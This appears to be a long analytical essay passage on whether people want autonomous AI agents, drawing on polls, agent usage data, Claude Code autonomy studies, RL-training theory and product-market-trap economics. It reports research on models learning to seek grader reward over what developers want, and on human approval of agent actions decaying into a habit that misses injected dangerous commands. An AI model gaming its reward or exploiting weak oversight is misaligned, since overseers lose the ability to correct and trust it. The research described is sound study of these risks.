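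Croud (2026), an advertising agency that helps brands get AI systems to recommend them, reports that 69% of 2,000 US adults would let AI buy something without their approval in at least one of ten categories, such as groceries or travel. Only 21% to 27% would allow it in any particular category. The share of people who accept at least one category rises with the number of categories in the survey. If a quarter of people accepted each category and their answers were unrelated, 76% would accept at least one out of five (1 − 0.75⁵) and 94% at least one out of ten (1 − 0.75¹⁰). ConsumerAffairs (2026) advises caution because Croud commissioned the research and announced the results itself.

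Other polls come from the payments company Visa (Chain Store Age, *Visa*), the marketing company Quad (Russell, *Trust, privacy concerns holding back consumers from AI shopping tool adoption*), the research and advisory firm Gartner (2026), and the polling company YouGov. PayPal and the software company Commerce surveyed online shoppers in Australia (AdNews, *Australian shoppers want agentic AI*, 2026).

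| Company behind the poll | What respondents would accept or want | Share |
|---|---|---:|
| Accenture | An agent handles shopping tasks while they keep full control | 74% |
| Croud | AI buys without approval in at least one of ten categories | 69% |
| Quad | An agent makes everyday purchases | 39% |
| Accenture | An agent makes the final decision, but they pay | 32% |
| Visa | An agent spends on its own without limits | 27% |
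| Croud | AI buys without approval in one particular category | 21–27% |
| Gartner | AI makes the purchase decision, in the most favourable category | 11% |
| Accenture | An agent completes transactions without approval | 10% |
| YouGov | AI makes purchases above $25 | 10% |
| PayPal and Commerce | AI helps at checkout | 4% |

Gartner surveyed only 322 people, but its margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why its figure is so far below Croud's. Letting AI make the "purchase decision" probably sounds like giving up more control than letting it buy some household essentials. Sponsorship may matter too, since Visa earns money from card payments and Croud from helping brands sell through AI, while Gartner used its results to advise marketers against fully autonomous shopping agents.

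Some people who reject autonomous shopping would let AI buy things with their approval, but many don't want it to complete purchases at all. In Croud's survey, 22% would let an agent buy groceries without approval, and 41% would use an AI checkout that asked for approval first, which leaves 59% who did not accept even that. For insurance renewals, requiring approval raised acceptance only from 24% to 31%. YouGov similarly found that 56% of Americans would not let AI shop for them at all, while 24% would if they could approve every transaction.

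Two surveys published about five weeks apart gave very different estimates of how many US adults use AI agents, probably because respondents understood the word "agent" differently. The fraud-prevention company SEON surveyed 2,026 adults and found that 68% used an AI agent for a personal task at least once a week (Bacudo, 2026, *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*). The public relations firm Channel V Media surveyed 7,675 adults and found that only 8% used agentic AI (Rijo, 2026, *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*). Many of SEON's respondents probably counted ordinary chatbots. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 68% of Americans use AI of any kind for personal purposes, and it is unlikely that all of them use agents every week. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans what first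 came to mind when they thought of AI, almost nobody mentioned agents.

SEON also found that 50% were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card for a purchase they had requested. Since the person has already decided to buy, the worry is more about fraud or mistakes than about giving up the choice. Better security might remove it.

### What happened when companies released agents

In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a general-purpose agent that could use a web browser to do things like buy the ingredients for a dinner party. The Information reports that its weekly users peaked at 4 million, about 11% of ChatGPT's paying customers, and fell below 1 million within a few months. OpenAI had hoped that 10% of all ChatGPT users would use it each week, but the peak was about 0.6% of the 680 million people who then used the chatbot weekly.

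A person with knowledge of the project told The Information that people didn't quite know what to do with such an agent. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that some customers didn't know it existed, and that it had problems with speed, reliability and security. The decline could therefore reflect weak demand, a weak product, or both. It also shows that launch figures are a poor guide to lasting use, since at least three-quarters of the paying users at the peak had stopped using the agent weekly.

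OpenAI's later agents have done better. Its coding agent, Codex, had about 2 million weekly users in March 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026), Codex passed 5 million at the end of May and 6 million on 12 July, then reached about 8 million a few days later. On 9 July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, which produces documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and can work on a project for hours. By 21 July, the two products together had more than 10 million weekly users.

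This growth looks more like the effect of a launch than of steadily growing trust. Codex gained only about a million users in the six weeks before 12 July, then about 2 million in days. Use of OpenAI's agents rose about 2.5 times in the week after it released GPT-5.6, the model behind ChatGPT Work. It's hard to tell how much of that rise came from the better model, because the new product arrived at around the same time and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had repeatedly reset limits on use to encourage people to do more. The Next Web also notes that OpenAI supplied the numbers itself, and that they don't show how many users pay or how often they return.

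Many people have also signed up for personal agents. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Meta's agent, Muse, in a month and a half. Accounts are weaker evidence than weekly use, because they include people who tried Muse only once. In September 2026, OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots, which can send email and make purchases without waiting for a request. They were first available to customers on its more expensive plans. OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), so it is too early to judge whether ordinary subscribers will keep using them.

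OpenClaw spread without a large company behind it. It is a free, open-source agent that people install on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. Its developer, Peter Steinberger, announced in January 2026 that it had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Stars work like bookmarks, so they don't measure use. But users chose to set up OpenClaw themselves, which takes some effort, rather than getting it from an employer or phone company. Its popularity shows that some enthusiasts want an agent with broad access to their digital lives.

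### How much freedom do coders give an agent?

User counts are weak evidence about autonomy. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, provides better evidence. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyses how long the agent works before stopping and how people supervise it.

Anthropic calls each stretch of work by Claude Code a turn, which ends when Claude Code finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over the months studied, but the longest turns grew much longer. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026, that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because many new users had joined or because people had returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

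Claude Code's default settings at the time required users to approve each action, though Anthropic has since changed the defaults in some of its products. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

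These figures are consistent, because someone who approves every action can refuse the next one instead of interrupting, while someone who has stopped approving actions has to step in when they notice a problem. If a session has four turns and interruptions are independent, a 9% rate means that an experienced user interrupts in about 31% of sessions, compared with 19% for a new user. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and only 7% of interruptions came from people who wanted to take the next step themselves. Experienced users seem to want fewer requests for permission while still being able to steer the agent.

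Automatic approval may have risen partly because people who distrust Claude Code gave up before their 750th session, leaving a group that was more trusting from the start. Anthropic's data on its own staff are better evidence that reliability matters. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic's staff are not typical customers, but they had the skills to notice whether the product was working.

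Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It notes that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that habits and trust matter as well as capability. It also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people nearly five hours. But that estimate measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model can run, and users may be cautious because of the gap Naam found between benchmarks and real work.

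A later Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looked at who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier judged that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Claude took about ten actions per instruction on average, and about 16 when it made most of the planning decisions.

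The agent also took more actions per instruction when users knew the subject well, averaging 12 with experts and five with novices. This may mean that people delegate more when they can specify the task well and recognise mistakes. If so, agents are less likely to run on broad goals from anyone soon, since many buyers will have less expertise in the work than the agent. However, the study leaves out sessions in which no person interacts with the agent, which Anthropic says make up a substantial share of activity, so it misses many of the most autonomous uses.

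### Does rising use show that people want autonomy?

The growth of Codex and ChatGPT Work is strong evidence that agents are rare partly for reasons other than lack of demand. Less than a year after ChatGPT Agent lost most of its users, OpenAI had ten times as many people using its newer agents each week. Some of them delegate hours of work. The comparison is imperfect because the newer products are aimed at clearer tasks and were easier to understand, but that is also a reason to attribute the earlier decline to the product rather than to a lasting lack of interest.

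Low prices make demand harder to judge. OpenAI offered ChatGPT Work to existing ChatGPT subscribers, and looser usage limits encouraged them to try more. Many might stop if they had to pay the full cost of the computing. Their use still shows demand at the current price, but whether it lasts will depend on whether the cost of running agents falls before companies raise their prices.

Employers may also require people to use AI. In the Rutgers survey, 44% of employed adults used AI for work and 31% said that their job required it. If everyone in the second group did use it, about 70% of workplace users were required to. The survey covers AI in general, so the share for agents could be quite different. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people who work with AI in healthcare, finance and management. They point out that the person using a system may not be the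 one who chose how autonomous it would be. Bank staff, for instance, had to explain loan decisions that an automated system had made.

A mandate is weak evidence of what workers want, but it does show that the firm wants something. Firms are buyers too, so a product can sell well even if the people who use it would rather not. Workers' wishes matter more for predicting how hard they will resist, or whether they will quietly do the work themselves.

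There is little direct evidence on whether people become happier with agents as they use them more. Experienced Claude Code users choose to approve fewer actions, and participants in Wheeler and colleagues' study wanted more automation where they had already used AI. The evidence from shopping looks less promising. In a Gartner survey of 846 US consumers in late 2025, 54% of those who had used AI for a recent purchase had to check everything it told them, and 62% had found some of its information a waste of time. These complaints suggest that the AI was unreliable.

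Nearly all this evidence concerns agents that do one task for minutes or hours. It doesn't show whether someone who lets an agent edit code for 45 minutes would also give it a broad goal and leave it alone for a week.

### How demand differs between kinds of work

People have given agents the most freedom in coding. Software work made up nearly half of the actions that Anthropic's models took through business customers' own programs. Programmers can catch many errors by running tests, and they can often undo a bad change. The average Claude Code user spends 20 hours a week with the tool. YouGov found that 68% of Americans would never trust AI to act for them without reviewing each action, but experienced Claude Code users let it do something close to that in over 40% of their sessions. The two groups are very different, but programmers would probably also have sounded more cautious before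 they tried agents.

Office work seems to be following. Writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20% of Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, and more than a million people used Codex for work other than software development by July. Willingness to pay is high, but in Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people wanted to hand over a workplace task entirely in only 11.1% of answers. An agent can draft a month-end report, but its user may still want to decide what the report says and will often have to answer for it.

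In shopping, people use AI widely but mostly as a tool. TechWyse's *77% of US Consumers Now Use AI to Shop* reports on a survey of 1,009 US consumers by Exploding Topics, a research company owned by the marketing firm Semrush. The most common limit respondents would set on purchases by a fully autonomous AI was $0. Amazon says more than 250 million customers used its shopping assistant in 2026, but that figure includes people who only asked it a question. The assistant can also buy an item automatically when its price falls to a level the customer has set, but this leaves the assistant little to decide, and the customer has 24 hours to cancel. Low use of more independent shopping agents may also reflect a lack of access. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that Amazon blocks agents from outside companies.

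People are more cautious when health or safety is at stake. Wheeler and colleagues' participants wanted AI to do a whole physical-health task in 10.4% of answers. In another poll by YouGov, 57% of Americans said they definitely would not let AI drive them and their family on the highway without human oversight, and 65% would refuse to fly on a passenger plane under those conditions. These answers may change with experience, but a mistake here can do far more harm than a wrong hotel booking, so human review is more likely to be worthwhile.

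Personal life had both the strongest support for delegating to AI and the strongest opposition to using it. Communication had the highest share of answers in favour of handing over the whole task, at 25.3%, and YouGov similarly found that 28% of Americans would let AI handle their calls and messages without oversight. For mental health and emotional support, 31.8% of answers rejected AI altogether. People who did want AI for this mostly wanted it to help them think something through. Of the written answers about coping with emotional distress, 91.9% asked for help or collaboration, and one participant wanted "a sounding board". More reliable agents would not make people want to hand over this task, because taking part in the conversation is what helps them.

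## Can autonomy arrive without anyone deciding on it?

Survey respondents and customers choose how much autonomy to accept, but AI systems can also become more autonomous without anyone choosing this. Training may make a model more persistent than its users asked for. A short program can turn a chatbot into an agent. People who have to approve every action may stop reading what they approve.

### Persistence as a by-product of training

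Some of the reinforcement learning that developers use on their leading models involves multi-step tasks. *The Five Stages of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks the process into tasks, a harness (the tools the model can use), rollouts (recorded attempts), rewards (scores for those attempts) and a trainer (which adjusts the model to score higher). Nobody has to tell the model to plan or to try again after a failure. If attempts that include planning score better, training makes planning more common. Planning could therefore emerge without anyone asking for it, as Carlsmith thought it might.

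Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this process with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. For a trait that is visible in a model's output, the equation is

Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*).

Here *T* is the average level of the trait, *s* is how strongly an output shows it, and *ω* is the factor by which one training step changes that output's probability. The covariance is positive when outputs that show the trait tend to become more likely. A trait can therefore spread even if it isn't rewarded directly, as long as it tends to occur in outputs that score well.

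Suppose a model retries after an error in 20% of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest. If each training step makes successful attempts 10% more likely relative to failed ones, the share of attempts with retries rises from 20% to only 20.3% after one step, but reaches about 63% after 100 steps, assuming the success rates stay the same.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model learning multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, which was often wrong. They rewarded only correct answers but also measured how much wrong suggestions swayed the model. The equation closely predicted how this tendency changed during training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes applying a similar method to 318 training runs. Predictions of how behaviour would change were more accurate when they combined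 how common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning with how much extra reward it earned.

Working persistently is very different from following bad suggestions, but it should be easier to select for because it helps a model finish tasks. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that developers often train agents in test environments where an automated scorer checks only whether the task is complete. An agent in such an environment earns nothing for stopping to ask a person a question. The paper also notes that selection continues after training, when a customer gives the next job to the agent that completed the last one.

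### What the theory of training predicts

Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed a more general framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. They verified it on several models and training setups, which is evidence that it can describe how traits spread. That evidence does not show that ordinary commercial training will produce agents that pursue broad goals for days.

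A forum post called *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes a model more likely to seek reward. In its mathematical model, an AI can succeed at a task either through habits specific to that task or by reasoning about what will earn reward. If the reasoning carries over to other tasks better than the habits do, each new kind of task gives the AI more practice at reasoning about reward, and with enough variety it comes to rely mainly on that, even if it rarely did at first. The mathematical model assumes that getting better at a task through habit does nothing to improve this reasoning. The author calls this and some other assumptions unrealistic and wants experiments to test them.

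Planning might spread in the same way because it is useful for many tasks. The author says the analysis could apply to other patterns of reasoning that help across much of training. But a reader pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well between tasks. Varied training may therefore favour general skills of all kinds, including many that have little to do with autonomy.

Experiments on reward-seeking have had mixed results. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The study taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo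 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the original finding, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect.

A model can seek reward without having ambitions of its own. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, another forum post, uses "motivation" for anything that favours actions expected to lead to a particular result, including a tendency to close every bracket in a piece of code. Trained tendencies can still appear where nobody planned for them. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) note that agents often pursue unintended goals outside the situations they trained in. They studied this in more than 100 training sequences.

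### How far training can go by itself

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and that engineers can't make them docile just by wishing it. But the page also says that AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. It is therefore hard to tell how much of a model's persistence is a by-product of training it to be effective, since a company that wanted persistent models would reward much the same behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that often kept trying where earlier ones would have stopped and returned to the user, but OpenAI had designed it to work autonomously for very long periods.

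Developers can also change what they reward. *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* argues that training on outcomes strengthens reasoning that is good at achieving outcomes. A commenter replied that the reward could also depend on how the model achieves them. For example, a developer could give a model credit for stopping to ask before it deletes a file. Models become persistent by accident only where developers have not thought about it or have decided that training them to stop and ask is not worth the resources.

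Reinforcement learning may also add less than its results suggest. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that it made only small, gradual changes in the models studied, mostly in features related to formatting. Adjusting those features directly recovered around 80% of the improvement. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning mainly draws out what a model has already learned, though other researchers think that long training can add new abilities. If the paper is right, training could make a model keep going for longer without giving it the judgment to choose sensible subgoals in an unfamiliar field.

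Training can still increase autonomy without any decision by the user. Suppose a coding agent used to stop and ask a question after ten minutes, and its successor works for an hour without asking under the same settings. But someone has to give the agent a goal, account access and money for computing, and leave it running. Training doesn't supply these, and a highly autonomous agent would need all of them for days at a time and in many fields.

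### From model to agent in a few lines of code

A language model by itself only produces text. To make it an agent, a programmer puts it in a loop, in which the model proposes an action, ordinary software runs it, and the result goes back to the model:

```
history = [goal]
repeat until the model reports that it has finished:
    action  = model(history)
    result  = run(action)
    history = history + [action, result]
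```

If the goal is to fix a bug, the model might first propose running the program's tests. The software runs them and returns an error message that mentions a file. The model then requests that file, proposes a correction and has the tests run again. Each pass through the loop adds to the history, so the model can take earlier steps into account.

In a supervised agent, an extra line before `run(action)` makes the program wait for a person's approval of each action. Anyone who can edit the program can delete that line, and the agent will then take every step without approval, using the same model.

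The loop is so simple that a developer can't easily withhold autonomy once it has released a capable model. Even if the developer's own product is only a chatbot, any customer whose programs can call the model can write the loop. OpenClaw reached its users this way. To prevent this, the developer would have to restrict access, monitor how customers use the model, or train it to keep asking for permission. These measures are much weaker for open-weight models, which people can download, run on their own computers and retrain. A developer that wants to withhold autonomy from such a model has to do so before releasing it.

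Someone does decide to write and run each loop, but nobody decides how many loops there will be or how much they will be able to do when a better model arrives. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single error ruins the job. The agent succeeds 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). With a model that gets 99.9% of steps right, it succeeds 90% of the time, and it completes a 1,000-step job about as often as the old model completed a 100-step one. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so these figures are illustrative. But a firm whose software automatically uses the newest model could find its agents working ten times as long between failures without changing its own code.

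Nothing in the loop limits an agent to one field or to short tasks, so in principle it can lead to a highly autonomous agent. In practice, an unreliable model keeps making mistakes for as long as the loop runs. AutoGPT, a free program that put a loop around OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, attracted a lot of attention but often got stuck. An agent also needs access to other companies' systems, which those companies can refuse, as Amazon does with outside shopping agents. Each pass through the loop costs money, so someone has to want the result enough to keep paying. The loop removes an engineering obstacle to autonomy, but this matters most once models are good enough to work in one.

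### When approval becomes a habit

A person can also remain in the loop without much influence over what the agent does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission requests. This alone doesn't show they were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, without running it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

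The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users and may have been less careful. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not for what, which may have made them more careful. Low stakes don't as easily explain the decline over a session, because the testers had no more at stake at the start than at the end.

A low catch rate greatly reduces the value of review. In the earlier example of an agent that pays invoices, 0.5% of payments were wrong, each error cost $200, and the reviewer caught 90% of them. With the testers' catch rate of *c* = 0.136 instead, the value of a review is

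*c*·*p*·*L* = 0.136 × 0.005 × $200 ≈ $0.14,

down from $0.90. If a careful review costs $0.50, as assumed there, it no longer pays. It would break even only if about one payment in 54 were wrong. At the 5% catch rate found late in sessions, a review is worth just $0.05.

Someone who approves by reflex doesn't spend a minute on each request, though. At $30 an hour, a two-second click costs less than $0.02, so even this poor review can be worth more than it costs. Delay is often the bigger problem. An agent that needs a click every few minutes can't work while its user is at lunch or asleep, and a user who stays to approve requests can't concentrate on anything else. This gives buyers a reason to give up a check that does little to protect them.

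Anthropic responded by replacing the person with software. Its automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands used in the study, and on 14 August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans for individuals and teams. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most Claude apps on those plans the following week. The figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product and also advertises the change in its report as a way to let Claude work for longer. Even if the new system is safer, it lets the agent do more between human decisions.

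### Did users choose this?

Many users had stopped approving each action before Anthropic changed the default. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already started in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about a certain type of command. As of June, nearly half of command-line users had written rules that approved some commands in advance, and most of these rules allowed almost anything. Writing such a rule takes deliberate effort, so these users probably wanted fewer interruptions. Anthropic's February study of Claude Code also found that experienced users turned on automatic approval more often.

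But people may opt out of permission requests because there are too many, not because they want an unsupervised agent. Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, adopted the automatic check because fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass permissions altogether. If Claude Code had asked only about the few riskiest commands, some engineers might have kept reviewing them. We can't tell from people's preference for autonomy over hundreds of interruptions what they would choose if supervision were less tedious.

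Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, thirteen times the rate for individual permission requests. They seem to have saved their attention for decisions about what the agent should do, where their knowledge of the project is most useful. They can also switch off the new default with a keyboard shortcut or a menu, and Anthropic didn't change the default for users who had already set their own. Users who know this and keep the automatic check are choosing to use it.

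Anthropic made the choice for anyone who never looks at the settings. Employers can make it too, as the healthcare company Garner Health did when it set the automatic check as the default for all 550 of its employees. A company that expects to benefit can therefore increase autonomy for many people at once, even if few of them asked for it.

So far this has produced agents that work for hours on tasks people have defined. The robotics company Nuro leaves research agents running overnight to improve their scores on its tests, and engineers review the work in the morning. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The October extension may bring the same habit to work other than coding, where mistakes can be harder to notice and undo. For an agent to run for a week on a broad goal, people would also have to stop reviewing its plans, but Claude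 Code's users still reject about two in five plans.

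## How can competition spread something its users would rather not have?

A firm that would like to keep reviewing its agents' plans may stop anyway if rivals that skip the review deliver sooner or charge less. Even a firm that doesn't trust the agents has reason to stop if it expects to lose more by keeping the review than by dropping it.

### Two firms that both end up worse off

Suppose two accounting firms of equal size compete for the same clients, and each can adopt highly autonomous agents. The agents cost a firm €2 million a year more than they save, including the cost of their mistakes, but they work so fast that the firm wins €5 million of profit from a rival that doesn't use them. A firm that adopts alone gains €3 million, and its rival loses €5 million. If both adopt, neither wins clients from the other, and each is €2 million worse off than before.

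The table shows the yearly change in profit in millions of euros, with firm A's first.

| | B holds back | B adopts |
|---|---:|---:|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −5, +3 |
| **A adopts** | +3, −5 | −2, −2 |

If B holds back, A does better by adopting, because +3 beats 0. If B adopts, A still does better by adopting, because −2 beats −5. B faces the same choice, so both adopt and both get a result they like less than the one they started with. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The firms' clients, however, may be pleased with the faster work.

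Changing any one of the four payoffs, for both firms alike, can remove the trap.

| Change | What happens |
|---|---|
| Adopting alone brings −1 instead of +3 | Neither firm wants to go first, but if one adopts anyway, the other follows. |
| Holding back alone costs 1 instead of 5 | One firm adopts, and the other does better without agents. |
| Adopting together brings +1 instead of −2 | Both firms adopt, and both are glad. |
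| Neither adopting brings −3 instead of 0, perhaps because accountants have become scarce | Both firms adopt, and both prefer this to a market without agents. |

Adoption is both certain and unwelcome only under the original order of payoffs, in which a firm does best by adopting alone, second best if neither firm adopts, third best if both adopt, and worst by holding back alone.

### When firms lay off each other's customers

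Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, arrive at the same kind of table by a different route. In their model, firms use AI to replace workers, who are also customers. Replacing a worker saves the firm *s*, but the worker then spends less, which costs all the firms in the market *ℓ* between them. With *N* equal firms, the one that made the cut bears only *ℓ*/*N* of this loss. If all tasks are equally easy to automate, a firm gains by automating when *s* is greater than *ℓ*/*N*, while the firms as a group gain only when *s* is greater than *ℓ*. They are in a trap when

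*ℓ*/*N* < *s* < *ℓ*.

Suppose each of two firms can save 8 by automating, but each firm that automates causes a loss of 10, which the two share equally. A firm that automates alone gains 8 − 5 = 3, and its rival loses 5. If both automate, each gets 8 − 10 = −2. These payoffs are the same as in the accounting firms example, although here neither firm takes clients from the other.

A monopolist would bear the whole loss of 10 and would keep its workers. With ten firms, each would bear only 1, so the gain from automating would rise from 3 to 7. More competition makes this trap harder to escape. The trap disappears if the replaced workers quickly find other jobs. If that reduced the loss from 10 to 6, two firms that both automated would each gain 2. A tax of 5 per replaced worker, equal to the harm done to the other firm, would also end the trap by turning the gain of 3 into a loss of 2. Hemenway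 Falk and Tsoukalas compare six policies, including a universal basic income and giving workers a share of profits, and find that only such a tax fully corrects the problem.

The argument depends on workers spending much of their income in the sector that lays them off (half of it, in one illustration). But former accountants, for example, spend very little on accounting. In most single industries, the savings from automation would far exceed the lost sales, so firms would be better off if they all automated. The model is more plausible for a whole economy, where people who lose their jobs cut back on everything, but the outcome then depends on how fast they find new work.

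### Why willingness to pay can mislead

Economists usually measure a product's value to someone by how much they would pay to have it, or accept to give it up, if everyone else's use stayed the same. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that this measure overstates the product's value when other people's use harms those without it.

Let *u*(1, *X*) be how well off someone is with the product when a share *X* of other people use it, and *u*(0, *X*) how well off they are without it. Set *u*(0, 0), the situation in which nobody has it, to zero. For a free product, there are two ways to calculate its value:

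Value of having it, given that others do: *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*)

Value of its existing at all: *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, 0) = *u*(1, *X*)

A student might feel $20 worse off if she and all her friends had an app than if none of them did, and $50 worse off if she were the only one without it. She would want $30 to give the app up, which makes it look valuable, but she would also pay $20 to have it removed from everyone's phones. She is in a product market trap because she values having the app while her friends use it but would prefer that nobody had it. This can happen only if other people's use harms those who abstain.

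The earlier *b*(*s*) is the most a buyer would pay for an agent when a share *s* of others has one, so it measures only the value of having one. Even if we knew what people would pay at every level of use, we could not tell whether they wished agents had never been invented.

Not everyone who uses such a product is trapped. *Product market traps in social media*, a policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), explains that the first people to join a platform usually benefit, because there is little to miss out on when they join. As the platform grows, more of the newcomers would rather it did not exist.

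### The price of quitting alone and quitting together

Bursztyn and colleagues measured both values in a 2023 experiment with more than 1,000 US college students. They first asked active users of TikTok or Instagram how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. Students knew that a computer would draw an offer at random, and that anyone chosen for the study would receive it only if it was at least as much as they had said they needed, so they had no reason to exaggerate.

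The researchers then repeated the question, but told students that they would also offer to pay all the other participants at the same university to deactivate. Finally, they had each student choose between no shutdown and a shutdown for every participant at the university, including that student. They attached varying sums of money to one of the options. A student who chose the shutdown when the alternative came with $40 was giving up $40 for it.

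For comparison, other students answered the same questions about navigation apps such as Google Maps. The table gives the averages from Bursztyn and colleagues' published appendix, rounded to the nearest dollar. A minus sign means the average student would pay for the shutdown.

| Value of four weeks' access | TikTok | Instagram | Navigation apps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| To a user who quits alone | $55 | $47 | $49 |
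| To a user, when others also get offers to quit | $39 | $37 | $41 |
| To a user, compared with a shutdown for all | −$24 | −$6 | $17 |
| To users and non-users, compared with a shutdown for all | −$43 | −$9 | – |

The average TikTok user asked for $55 to quit alone but would have paid $24 for everyone on campus to quit. This implies that users valued a campus without TikTok about $79 more than being the only one without it. Students who did not use TikTok would have paid $65 on average to shut it down, so the harm to people who don't use it seems large by either measure. Bursztyn and colleagues found that 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid for a shutdown.

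The evidence for Instagram is weaker than these averages suggest. Its average of −$6 is less than one standard error from zero, and more than half of its users preferred to keep it running. Few people use navigation apps because they fear missing out, yet the apps' value still fell by $32 between the first question and the last, and 26% of users put a negative value on them. Some of the fall may therefore come from the way people answer the last question. If all $32 did, and TikTok's figure contained the same error, TikTok's average would be about +$8. But the share of TikTok users who would pay for a shutdown is more than twice the share for navigation apps, so many TikTok users probably are in a trap.

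All the participants were students, and only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users approached agreed to take part. Those who would miss the platforms most may have refused. The shutdown would have covered one campus for four weeks, which is very different from a world without TikTok, because friends elsewhere would have kept using it. The shutdown never took place, because the researchers had promised it only at universities where they recruited two-thirds of the students, and they didn't reach that share at any of them. Students in the Instagram group estimated, on average, a 45% chance that the researchers would reach it.

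### Has anyone measured such a trap for AI?

The closest study concerns chatbots for schoolwork. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked roughly 2,000 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom the most they would pay for a three-month AI subscription, normally $60, for their teenager. Each parent answered for four cases, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their area used AI, and the researchers paid out on some of the choices.

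Parents would pay over 60% more when 80% of peers used AI than when 20% did. Each extra ten percentage points added about $1.83. Some parents also read about an experiment in which students who had used AI without restrictions later did nearly 20% worse in a test without it. This made them more pessimistic about AI's effects but hardly changed what they would pay. It did increase the share who preferred that no student be allowed to use AI, which was 57%, compared with 44% among the other parents.

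Parents probably paid more out of fear of falling behind, rather than because they took other families' use as a sign of quality. Some gave this fear as their reason for allowing AI while supporting a ban. When the researchers told some parents in a further group that 40% of teenagers used AI and others that 80% did, the two sets of parents did not differ significantly in how good they thought the product was.

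But fear of falling behind accounts for only part of the demand. The figures imply that parents would pay somewhat under $20 on average when peer use was lowest and under $30 when it was highest. Most of the demand was therefore present at the lowest level of peer use, and even the highest average was less than half the subscription's price. The question about a ban also involved no money. In the social media study, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the platform, but when money was at stake, the preference for a world without the platform was stronger for TikTok. Answers given with no money at stake may be just as unreliable for AI.

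Studies of what AI is worth to its users usually measure only how much one person would have to be paid to give it up while others keep using it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimate that the average US user would want $124.50 to give up all AI chatbots for a month, though the median is only about $11. Their question was hypothetical, and they note that they leave out effects on other people. TikTok also looked valuable when measured this way.

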